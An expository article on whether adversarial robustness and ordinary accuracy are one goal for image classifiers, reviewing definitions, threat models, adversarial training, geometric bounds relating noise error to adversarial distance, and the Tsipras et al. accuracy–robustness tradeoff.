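# Robustness and ordinary accuracy as research goals in machine learning

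## Accuracy, robustness and the question of whether they are one goal

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "aeroplane" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples whose correct labels they already know, instead of writing rules by hand. The model is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. Developers then judge it by its accuracy, which is how often it labels new examples correctly. Adversarial robustness is a different standard, which measures how often the model stays right when someone chooses or alters the input to make it fail. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

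A model with high ordinary accuracy can have almost no robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. When a simple attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network classified only 6.4% correctly.

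Specialists have disagreed about whether this gap might close as models improve or might need separate work. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, states in a set of slides that no AI system can maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". Others hold that a model that makes fewer errors of any kind gives an attacker fewer openings. Comparing these positions requires exact definitions.

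### Standard and robust accuracy

Write x for an input, y for its correct label and f(x) for the model's answer. Suppose that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The standard error is the model's average error over that distribution:

standard error = E[ 1{ f(x) ≠ y } ]

E stands for the average over examples (x, y), and 1{ } equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is one minus this number. For the robust version, an attacker may add a change δ to each input, of size at most ε, the perturbation radius:

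robust error at radius ε = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of how large a change is. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, no pixel's value may change by more than ε. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error, so an input counts towards it only if the model answers correctly under every allowed change. Because leaving the input unchanged is allowed, robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy, and a model with perfect robust accuracy also has perfect standard accuracy. Perfect standard accuracy does not guarantee perfect robust accuracy, and of two imperfect models, the one with higher standard accuracy may have lower robust accuracy.

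A single photograph can show the difference between accuracy and robustness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took an image from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and a recognition network called GoogLeNet. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would increase the network's loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss. This corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the change, but the network gave the altered image a different label. If the original label was right, the photograph counts as a success when measuring standard accuracy and a failure when measuring robustness to changes of up to 0.007 per pixel value.

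Standard error and robust accuracy can both be defined by the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call the error set in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Standard error is the probability that a natural input falls inside the error set, and robust accuracy is the probability that a natural input lies further than ε from the nearest point in it. This assumes that a small change never alters the true label, as Ford and colleagues acknowledge. The error set also has a volume, which includes images that no camera would produce. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a set with a small volume may still lie close to most points, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

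### What the attacker may do

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which is a description of the assumed attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without one, because either no experiment could refute it or any experiment could.

An untargeted attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attacker needs a particular one. For example, someone who writes malicious software wants the detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program by mistake.

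The radius ε is only one way to limit an attacker's capabilities, and often an unrealistic one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they can submit. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter must keep the match watchable, though viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer can build an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. Someone who steals a phone with a face lock can show the camera anything. None of these attackers makes invisible changes to a randomly chosen image, which is the situation the formula for robust error describes.

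The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's full details, including its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Authors use "black-box" loosely, however, and some give the attacker less access than that. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) distinguishes four grades, from white-box through grey-box and black-box to "no-box", where the attacker has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is public and only a replaceable key is secret.

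The NIST (2025) taxonomy uses "evasion" for attacks on the input at the time of use and "poisoning" for attacks that tamper with the training data or the model itself. It does not cover inaccuracy that occurs without an attacker. Even for deliberate attacks, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because a hidden trigger planted during training and a sticker that degrades recognition pose different risks.

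### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on the examples as they come. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small after an attacker has done its worst:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Mądry and colleagues centred their work on this min-max problem. They used the loss instead of the 0-or-1 error count because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The inner maximisation is an attack, which they carried out with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the allowed radius, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the radius if it has left, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of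 0 to 255. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the altered images instead of the originals.

Danskin's theorem implies that this procedure moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neural networks satisfy neither condition exactly, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The loss under attack fell steadily during training. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of five examples, the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that gradient methods were not missing nearby inputs with much higher loss, but conceded that isolated ones could exist.

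### Why measured robustness is an upper estimate

The maximum in the definition of robust error is usually too hard to compute, so researchers run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. A deliberate search like this is far more likely to find an error than random testing is. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault in a system that fails once in a billion. But an error may still exist even if the attack fails to find one.

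The measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network depended on how thoroughly the attack searched for images the network would mislabel. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the radius were the same each time, so its robust accuracy was at most 45.8%. Accuracy also depended on the attacker's knowledge of the network. It was 64.2% when the altered images came from running the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy.

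A defence can also defeat a particular attack without removing the errors the attack was designed to find, for instance by making the gradients useless as a guide. Evaluators therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, still stresses that success against random corruption is no evidence of robustness against an adaptive adversary.

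### Two assumptions that an attacker breaks

Standard accuracy predicts how well a model will do in use if its inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution as the training data and none depends on the others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) names two ways an attacker can violate this assumption.

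A model may receive inputs from outside its training distribution. Altered photographs and defaced stop signs are familiar examples, but an unaltered photograph can also fool a model. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged it only as "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model.

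Inputs also need not be independent, because an attacker who finds one that the model gets wrong can send it again at every opportunity. In the simplest version, the test set attack, the attacker sends ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, then repeats that one.

Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda* that robust accuracy accounts for an attacker's ability to change an input but not the ability to choose which input to start from. The max in the formula is taken over changes to an input, while the average is still taken over starting inputs that arrive at random. This is reasonable in some settings. An intruder who must walk up to a guarded door with a camera has only one face to start from and risks arrest at each failed attempt, so it is useful to know what share of people could get through with some disguise. If the intruder can buy a copy of the same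 recognition system and search at home for a face and disguise that work together, the average is a much less useful measure of the danger.

### The disagreement of 2018

Goodfellow also co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which includes his dissent from part of its argument. Gilmer and colleagues criticise well over fifty papers that propose defences against small perturbations, mostly for security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found none. They also noticed that many of the defences raised the ordinary error rate. An attacker free to send other inputs could exploit those extra mistakes, so they advise treating any rise in test error as a loss of security unless shown otherwise.

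This advice rests on a broader claim about the error set. Defenders rarely know what attackers want or what they can do, and an attacker who can submit any input can use any error. According to the main text, a classifier that is wrong over a larger volume of inputs therefore "intuitively should only be easier to attack". The text adds that the relevant inputs are those the attacker's restrictions allow.

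Goodfellow replies under his own name in section 4.2.1 that the volume of errors is not relevant in most cases. Traditional supervised learning is concerned with how often errors occur on an i.i.d. test set, while security involves other concerns, including whether errors are easy to find, shared by different models and highly repeatable. His example is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that changed GoogLeNet's answer. The inputs it picks out have no volume, just as points on a page have no area, but for most undefended models they are errors with very high probability, and an attacker who knows the method can find them directly.

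If one model is wrong on every input that fools a second model, and on others besides, then anything that fools the second also fools the first. In that case, the main text is right about an attacker who wants only a wrong label. But nothing guarantees that the errors of two separately trained models nest in this way. When the errors lie in different places, comparing their volumes does not show which model an attacker would break first, and Goodfellow's example has force. This does not imply that removing errors is pointless. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow goes further and argues that a lower error rate or a smaller volume gives no defence against someone who can repeat an input, so other mechanisms are needed.

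The lecture, whose written version is dated June 2018, a month before the joint paper, puts the point more constructively. Until recently, Goodfellow says there, research on adversarial examples and ordinary supervised learning had seemed "fully aligned", since both came down to making the model better. They still share that goal, but security also needs goals of its own. Given two models with the same error volume, he would prefer, for reasons of security:

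- the model with lower confidence on its mistakes;
- the model whose mistakes are harder to find;
- a model with some randomness in it, which does not keep making the same mistake on the same input;
- a model whose mistakes are worth less to the attacker or cost the defender less;
- a model that is harder to reverse-engineer by sending it inputs and watching what comes out;
- a model less exposed to transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

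Goodfellow offers these as research directions that differ in kind, and gives no experiment to rank them. How much a mistake helps an attacker depends on the setting as much as on the model. If a face-recognition system mistakes an intruder for someone else who isn't allowed in, the intruder still can't enter. Reverse engineering and transfer are closely linked, because an attacker without access to a model's details can train a substitute, perhaps by imitating the target's answers, then attack the substitute and send the results to the target. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that the lecture reproduces, images built to fool four networks together reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which was not used to make them, to between 0% and 6%.

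The three quantities defined so far, standard accuracy, robust accuracy and error volume, also don't reflect these preferences. They count a low-confidence mistake the same as a high-confidence one, and an error found in ten attempts the same as one that takes ten million to find.

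## How the size of a model's error set limits its distance from errors

In his list, Goodfellow assumes that two models with the same error volume can differ in how safe they are. Ford and colleagues make the strongest case for reducing the volume anyway. They relate a classifier's error rate on images with random noise to the distance between a clean image and the nearest error. If the relation is tight, reducing errors in noise also moves errors farther from clean images, so a single objective covers both kinds of work.

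Their noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by an independent random amount from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They measure distance in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

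### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose a classifier labels a clean image x₀ correctly, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane at distance d from x₀. The errors are all the points on the far side of the plane, a set called a half-space. A linear model with two classes has exactly this kind of error set.

When noise moves the image, only the movement at right angles to the plane decides whether the image crosses it. That movement is a weighted sum of the pixel changes. Because the changes are independent and Gaussian, the sum is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image is an error if this one number exceeds d, so the error rate in noise, μ, is

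μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the error rate μ is under one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the distance is positive.

Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy image is much further away because thousands of small pixel changes add up to a length of about σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, this length is 5.54. A model that fails on one in a hundred random changes of that length therefore has an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions, the same noise would move a point by only about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

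The gap arises because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. A plane that slices off even 1% of the surface must pass near the centre, where the clean image sits. By the same reasoning, according to slides from ICML, a machine-learning conference, a 1% error rate on longer random changes, of length 79, implies an adversarial example at length 0.5.

The formula also implies that the error rate must fall a great deal to move the nearest error much farther away. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.26. Moving it to 0.5, slightly more than twice the distance at 1%, requires μ = Φ(−5), or about 3 errors in 10 million, which is some 35,000 times lower than 1%. For heavier noise (σ = 0.6), Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5.0 away, and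 changes of that length are still barely visible in an ImageNet photograph.

### A bound for error sets of any shape

The boundary of a neural network is not flat. For error sets of any shape, Ford and colleagues turn to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s. Take noisy versions of x₀, and let μ be the share of them that fall in the error set E. For any distance ε,

P[a noisy image lies within ε of E] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

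Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that, when μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this bound when the error set is a half-space. For any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 95% lie within 0.4.

The expression −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) appears in both results but describes different distances. The linear formula gives the distance from the clean image to the nearest error when the boundary is flat. The isoperimetric inequality holds for any boundary, but it limits the distance to errors from noisy images, which in the CIFAR-10 example are already about 5.54 away from the clean image. It does not limit the clean image's distance from errors.

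A hypothetical classifier could be right on every image within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong on every image farther away. In noise of σ = 0.1, it would fail about 1% of the time, and half of the noisy images would lie within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean image x₀ would be 5.71 from the nearest error. Training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but the theorem does not rule it out, so the claim about clean images depends on experimental evidence.

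### How closely trained networks follow the formula

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained ordinarily or on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most distances were close to the linear prediction. These distances are upper estimates because PGD can miss the nearest error. The search covered only distances up to 1.

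Adversarial training and training on noise each improved both accuracy in noise and distance from errors, but noise training improved accuracy more and adversarial training improved distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, and its errors were further away than its error rate in noise implied. Some of its robustness therefore came from something other than a lower error rate in noise.

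The prediction can also be accurate for one wrong label but miss a closer error with a different label. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be 0.246 away from the photograph, and a targeted attack found one 0.189 away. An untargeted attack found an error with a different label 0.024 away.

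To test the isoperimetric bound, the researchers ran PGD from 1,000 noisy versions of each test image. In all five networks they examined, the median distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum. These networks therefore could not increase the distance from noisy images to errors much without making fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to a reduction in errors in noise.

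Networks trained on noisy images still made many errors on noisy test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For about 40% of test images, another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy versions. If the decision boundary is flat, each of those test images is within a distance of 0.31 of an error.

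Ford and colleagues also propose measuring accuracy in noise as an easy check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had only made gradients useless to an attacker. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this check would have raised doubts about them before anyone designed an adaptive attack.

### Corruptions that break the pattern

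The link is weaker for other kinds of damage to an image. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark of common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels unless marked otherwise. Shot noise resembles the grain of a dim photograph, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise, σ up to 0.1 |
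|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Contrast, most severe level | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on every type of noise in the benchmark and raised the overall average, but it made fog and contrast changes much more damaging. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, but that explains only part of this. The adversarially trained network was 8 percentage points behind the ordinary one at the mildest contrast level and 30 points behind at the most severe. Ford and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

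In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici conclude that the two are independent. They studied a broad range of changes, including Gaussian noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast. Their conclusion conflicts with any general claim that robustness to attack and robustness to corruption are one property. It conflicts less with the narrower claim about Gaussian noise, which is supported by a geometric argument that does not apply to fog.

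The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception even for Gaussian noise. It withstands small pixel changes, but Ford and colleagues found it less accurate than an ordinary network on noisy images. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

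This is probably because the network learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as black or white. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are already near 0 or 1, so a threshold in the middle erases any change of up to 0.3. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 can make larger changes, and would push about one background pixel in twenty past a threshold of 0.5. The resulting boundary is far from flat, so the linear formula does not apply. Poor accuracy in noise is therefore a warning about a defence, but does not by itself prove that the defence has failed.

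### Errors on two concentric spheres

The results so far concern errors on noisy images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a similar bound based on ordinary test error, for an artificial task, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The inputs are random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. The attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the true label never changes and the altered point is still one that the task could produce naturally.

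A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues, in their paper on threat models, describe the test error in this work as below 10⁻⁸. Sampling alone cannot establish a rate that low, since 20 million trials without a mistake show only that it is probably below about 1.5 in 10 million. A simpler network in the sphere study offers better evidence because a formula gives its approximate error rate. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one for each dimension, and the network classifies every point correctly only if they all lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained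 on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point in the directions where they do the most harm.

Whatever the network, a small error rate on the inner sphere forces errors to be close. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

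Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

The error set of a given size that is furthest on average from other points on the sphere is a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, most of the sphere's surface is near the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of it must extend almost to the equator. On the approximate curve that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues plot, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of 0.10 to the nearest error, and doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about 2 in a million. They trained 60 networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and the measured distances were close to the curve.

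On this task, a defender cannot move a model's errors much farther from its inputs without reducing test error, and a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. The ellipsoid network became a perfect classifier when it trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. But when the same network started from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss kept falling while its worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, which is only a stand-in for the number of errors, so even on this task it could lower that loss while making the model less robust.

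### Test error on natural images

Photographs and digits vary more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly on a sphere. MNIST images vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical error set, a half-space that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. There is no evidence that a network could learn the hypothetical set, but its existence means that a 1% error rate does not force errors to be close to the images.

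Other researchers have estimated how much of the problem comes from "concentration of measure", the tendency of high-dimensional data to lie close to any set that contains a fair share of it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate concentration from samples and concluded that it was not the only cause of adversarial examples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the earlier method found an error set with a robust error of 18.1%. With the same allowance for ordinary errors, the refined method found one with a robust error of only 6.3%, which would correspond to robust accuracy above 93%. Such a classifier may again be impossible to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), which reviews this work, also treats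 concentration as a minor part of the explanation and argues that any estimate of the limit must account for the labels.

These estimates only partly support treating robustness and accuracy as a single goal. The error rate in Gaussian noise limits how far errors can be from noisy images, and for many trained networks it also predicts how far they are from clean ones. The error rate on clean photographs sets a much looser limit. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 97% is not guaranteed to move the remaining errors further away, because the known bounds already allow them to be much further away than they are. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also describes problems whose geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable even for a classifier with no ordinary test error.

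### Errors that random search would never find

Goodfellow replied to Gilmer and colleagues that the fast gradient sign method finds errors in a set of zero volume. This reply concerns a different weakness in the argument. The zero-volume set contains only the attack's outputs, one altered image for each test image, rather than all of the model's errors.

A neural network's scores change continuously, so if a wrong label clearly scores highest at one point, it also scores highest in some small region around that point. Gaussian noise has a positive chance of landing in any such region. A network with an error rate of exactly zero in Gaussian noise would therefore have no errors for the attack to find, so Goodfellow's example does not contradict the mathematics of Ford and colleagues.

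His objection applies to every error rate above zero. With a flat boundary at distance 1 and noise of σ = 0.1, the error rate is Φ(−10), or about 8 in 10²⁴, so no feasible amount of random testing would reveal a mistake. But the gradient still points directly at the boundary. A defender can therefore make errors extremely rare in noise without making them much harder to find for an attacker who uses the gradient.

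Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on ImageNet networks in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 94.2% of images for ResNet50, a widely used design. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. At least one of these changes caused a mistake on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images. For VGG19, another design, the figures were 97.1% and 1.4%.

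This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' result because the random changes differ in length. If the boundary is flat, a random change to these images, which have 150,528 dimensions, would have to be about 118 times as long as the distance to the boundary for 2,000 attempts to produce one expected error. In the ICML example, that ratio is 158. Changes only ten times as long as the distance should almost always be harmless, and they were. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary and random changes of a fixed length, the chance of crossing shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

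Their CIFAR-10 results fit the assumption of a flat boundary less well. They trained small networks to distinguish two classes. Random search, using changes ten times as long as the attack's, fooled the networks on about 41% of vulnerable test images. A flat boundary at the measured distance would give roughly one success in 70 million attempts, so 2,000 attempts should almost never work. Either the boundaries curve sharply at that scale or the attack missed nearer errors.

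The two groups also give different practical advice based on the same geometry. Ford and colleagues recommend that defenders report accuracy in noise, and found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attack. Sutton and colleagues consider random noise an inefficient way to find or remove adversarial examples. On their CIFAR-10 networks, training with large noise barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. Accuracy in noise can still be informative if the noise is strong enough to cause errors that a test can count, but finding no errors in weaker noise is almost no evidence of robustness to attack.

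### Tests on more recent networks

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, extended the idea beyond noise around individual photographs. For each class, they estimated how many dimensions are occupied by the region of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from images of random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident enough. The number of dimensions matters because a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every image.

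For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the regions had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, real images of a class occupied about 10 dimensions. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text instead of sorting them into fixed classes, they had more than 135,000, and a prompt of random letters gave as large a region as "a photo of a bedroom".

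Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. Networks whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy, and images tended to lie further from those regions. Even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than real images occupy.

This supports the view that robustness requires removing a large volume of wrong answers, but the evidence is a correlation, and the two quantities are not fully independent. The sampling stops as soon as the network is confident, so if random noise needs little adjustment, the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise they started from. A high estimated dimension may therefore partly reflect how close the region was to the starting noise. The volume also consists mostly of images that no camera would take, and standard accuracy does not measure it. The ordinarily trained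 CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

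## When the most accurate classifier cannot be the most robust

For some tasks, no classifier is both accurate and robust, although the geometry of high-dimensional space does not by itself rule out such a classifier for photographs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a task and proved that, past a certain point, any gain in standard accuracy lowers the best possible robust accuracy. More data or a larger model would not remove this conflict, because it lies in the task itself.

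### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 numerical features. The first is a strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so its average differs only slightly between the classes.

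With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses the sign of a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. But averaging all the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, which is small compared with a weak feature's natural spread. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, the mean for the other class. The averaging classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature stays 95% accurate.

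### The bound for every classifier

A cleverer combination of strong and weak features might seem able to do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. For an attacker with ε of at least 2η, any classifier obeys this rule:

if standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ, then robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

To see why, let u be the classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and v its error rate on inputs whose strong feature is misleading. Its standard error is

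p·u + (1 − p)·v

Consider an input with label +1 and a strong feature of +1. After the attack, its weak features follow the distribution for label −1. It now looks just like an ordinary input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it is right about the attacked input only as often as it is wrong about the ordinary one, which is v. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a misleading strong feature is u. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

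p·v + (1 − p)·u

Because p is at least one half, this is never more than p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which gives the bound.

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches. Each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points. The bound is nearly tight, because a classifier that used the strong feature for a random fifth of inputs and averaged the weak features for the rest would have about 99% standard accuracy and 19% robust accuracy.

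The training objective determines which kind of classifier training produces. Tsipras and colleagues studied a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on a version of the task with slightly more informative weak features. Minimising the ordinary loss gave more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss gave standard and robust accuracies that were both p. These results assume unlimited data, so overfitting does not explain the fragile classifier.

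### Fragile patterns in real images

The theorem is relevant to photographs only if they contain something like the weak features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they do. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. In the task above, the attack lowers this average from 0.03 to −0.03 for a weak feature and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong feature.

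Their main experiment trained networks on images that seem to have the wrong labels. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They then altered the image slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", and stored it with that label. A person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

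The altered images might have contained some visible evidence of the new class. To guard against this, Ilyas and colleagues also used a fixed rule to choose each new label from the old one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that relied on anything a person could recognise would then learn the wrong classes and do worse than chance on the test. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small alterations, which contain patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs.

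This would also help explain transfer, because an attack on one network should work on separately trained networks if they learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 to make the images with fixed-rule labels, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

Another of their experiments removed fragile patterns instead. For each original image, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced the same internal activity as the original in an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images had some robust accuracy. A network trained on a control set, built the same way but using an ordinary network, had good standard accuracy and almost no robustness.

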